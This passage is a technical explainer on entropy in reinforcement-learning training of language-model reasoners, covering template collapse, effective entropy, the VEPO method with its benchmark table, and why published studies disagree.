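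Responses can also lose variety across questions. *RAGEN-2* describes multi-turn agents whose entropy stays stable while their reasoning turns into boilerplate that hardly depends on the input, which it calls template collapse.

Suppose a model chooses evenly among four stock plans whatever the question. The entropy of that choice is 1.386 nats, but the plan is unrelated to the question. If instead there are four equally common kinds of question and the model always uses the right plan for each, the entropy is zero, but the kind of question can be determined from the plan. Mutual information, which measures how much information the question and plan share, is zero in the first case and 1.386 nats in the second. In *RAGEN-2*'s experiments, an estimate of mutual information correlated with final performance much more strongly than entropy did.

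### Effective entropy

Instead of splitting entropy after training, a method can reward only the part that belongs to correct answers. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, define effective entropy as

H_eff = −Σ π(answer) ln π(answer), over correct answers only

Wrong answers contribute nothing to effective entropy. If p is again the probability of a correct answer, effective entropy equals p × H_right − p ln p, so it rises when the model is right more often or when its correct answers vary more. In the made-up example, it rises from 1.56 nats before training to 2.58 afterwards, while total entropy falls. The final value is the same whether or not the model has lost a strategy, because effective entropy counts different wordings as different answers.

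VEPO adds effective entropy to the GRPO objective with a coefficient of α = 0.0001. This gives each correct answer an extra push proportional to its surprise minus 1, where surprise is −ln π for the whole answer, and gives wrong answers no extra push. A correct answer with a surprise of 200 nats gets about twice the extra push of one with 100 nats.

Fu and colleagues prove that, for any α up to 1, the policy that maximizes reward plus effective entropy spreads probability evenly over all correct answers and gives wrong ones none. An ordinary sequence-entropy bonus would always leave some probability on wrong answers, which vastly outnumber correct ones. But the checking program tests only the final result, and most possible texts that end in the right number are rambling or nonsensical, so a policy that reached this optimum would write very poor solutions. Training stays far from that point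 because VEPO reinforces only answers that the model writes.

The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. The fourth row shows a control that gives every correct answer the same extra push, however likely it was.

| Method | 1.5 billion: accuracy | 1.5 billion: pass@32 | 7 billion: accuracy | 7 billion: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4 | 70.1 | 58.9 | 77.2 |
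| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 48.7 | 69.5 | 59.2 | 76.9 |
| AEPO | 48.5 | 70.7 | 59.3 | 78.1 |
| Equal push for correct answers | 49.2 | 70.8 | 59.9 | 77.7 |
| VEPO | 50.6 | 71.6 | 61.1 | 78.5 |

VEPO beat GRPO by about two points in accuracy at both model sizes, and three further pairs of runs gave gains of 1.9 to 2.4 points. The control accounts for somewhat less than half of the gain, so part of VEPO's benefit comes from reinforcing correct answers more. On the larger model, VEPO's pass@32 was 0.4 points higher than AEPO's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

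Token entropy can overstate exploration. Judged by token entropy alone, one baseline, which reduces how much the model learns from unlikely tokens, would seem to have explored the most, because its token entropy surged after about step 150. But its effective entropy stayed below that of the plain entropy bonus, its scores levelled off or fell, and its final accuracy on the larger model was 55.6%, below GRPO's.

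Fu and colleagues also counted strategies directly. They took the 441 MATH500 problems for which GRPO and VEPO each produced at least eight correct answers in 32 attempts, and compared exactly eight correct answers per method on each problem so that higher accuracy could not inflate the count. A program grouped the answers by how similar their reasoning was, using a threshold that the researchers set before comparing the methods. On human-labelled pairs of answers, 88% of the pairs the program matched shared a strategy, and it matched 84% of all the pairs that shared one.

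VEPO's answers contained an average of 2.68 strategies per problem, 16% more than GRPO's 2.31. The largest group of similar answers held 61% of VEPO's answers and 68% of GRPO's. The gain remained when the researchers used a different program to compare answers or matched the answers' lengths.

This is the most direct evidence that a training method can increase the variety of correct solutions, but it covers only problems that both models solve fairly often, and exploration matters most on the others. The comparison also leaves out the entropy bonus and AEPO, so we can't tell from it whether raising ordinary token entropy would have added strategies too.

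### Why the studies disagree

The researchers disagree partly because they measure entropy at different times. Cui and colleagues follow one model through training, during which it learns and becomes more certain at the same time, so low entropy goes with a high score. Petrenko and colleagues compare runs that kept different amounts of entropy during training. Both relationships can hold at once, since every run may improve as its entropy falls while the runs that lose entropy more slowly reach higher final scores.

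The usefulness of entropy also depends on the task and the starting model. When a model can already solve most problems, more certainty mainly prevents avoidable mistakes, and using entropy to try alternatives gains little. Qwen3's results on AIME fit this pattern. When a model fails most of the time, as Qwen3 did at first on AppWorld, it learns new things mainly from rare successes, and it stops improving if its policy no longer produces them.

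How well entropy tracks performance also depends on the score. Concentrating on one reliable solution can raise accuracy per attempt, but keeping several unlikely solutions possible can raise pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct. In *Revisiting Entropy*, entropy correlated with pass@64 on every mathematics test but barely correlated with accuracy on most of them.

The main difficulty is that nobody can change entropy alone. An entropy bonus, a clipping limit and a rule that protects certain tokens each change which answers the model learns from, so they affect more than entropy. Three methods in *Revisiting Entropy* ended with almost the same entropy, between 0.197 and 0.209 nats, but their pass@64 differed: 75.8% for Clip-Cov, 74.4% for KL-Cov and 72.1% for an adaptive bonus. That 3.7-point spread is as large as the gap between Clip-Cov and a version of GRPO with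 a tenth of Clip-Cov's entropy.
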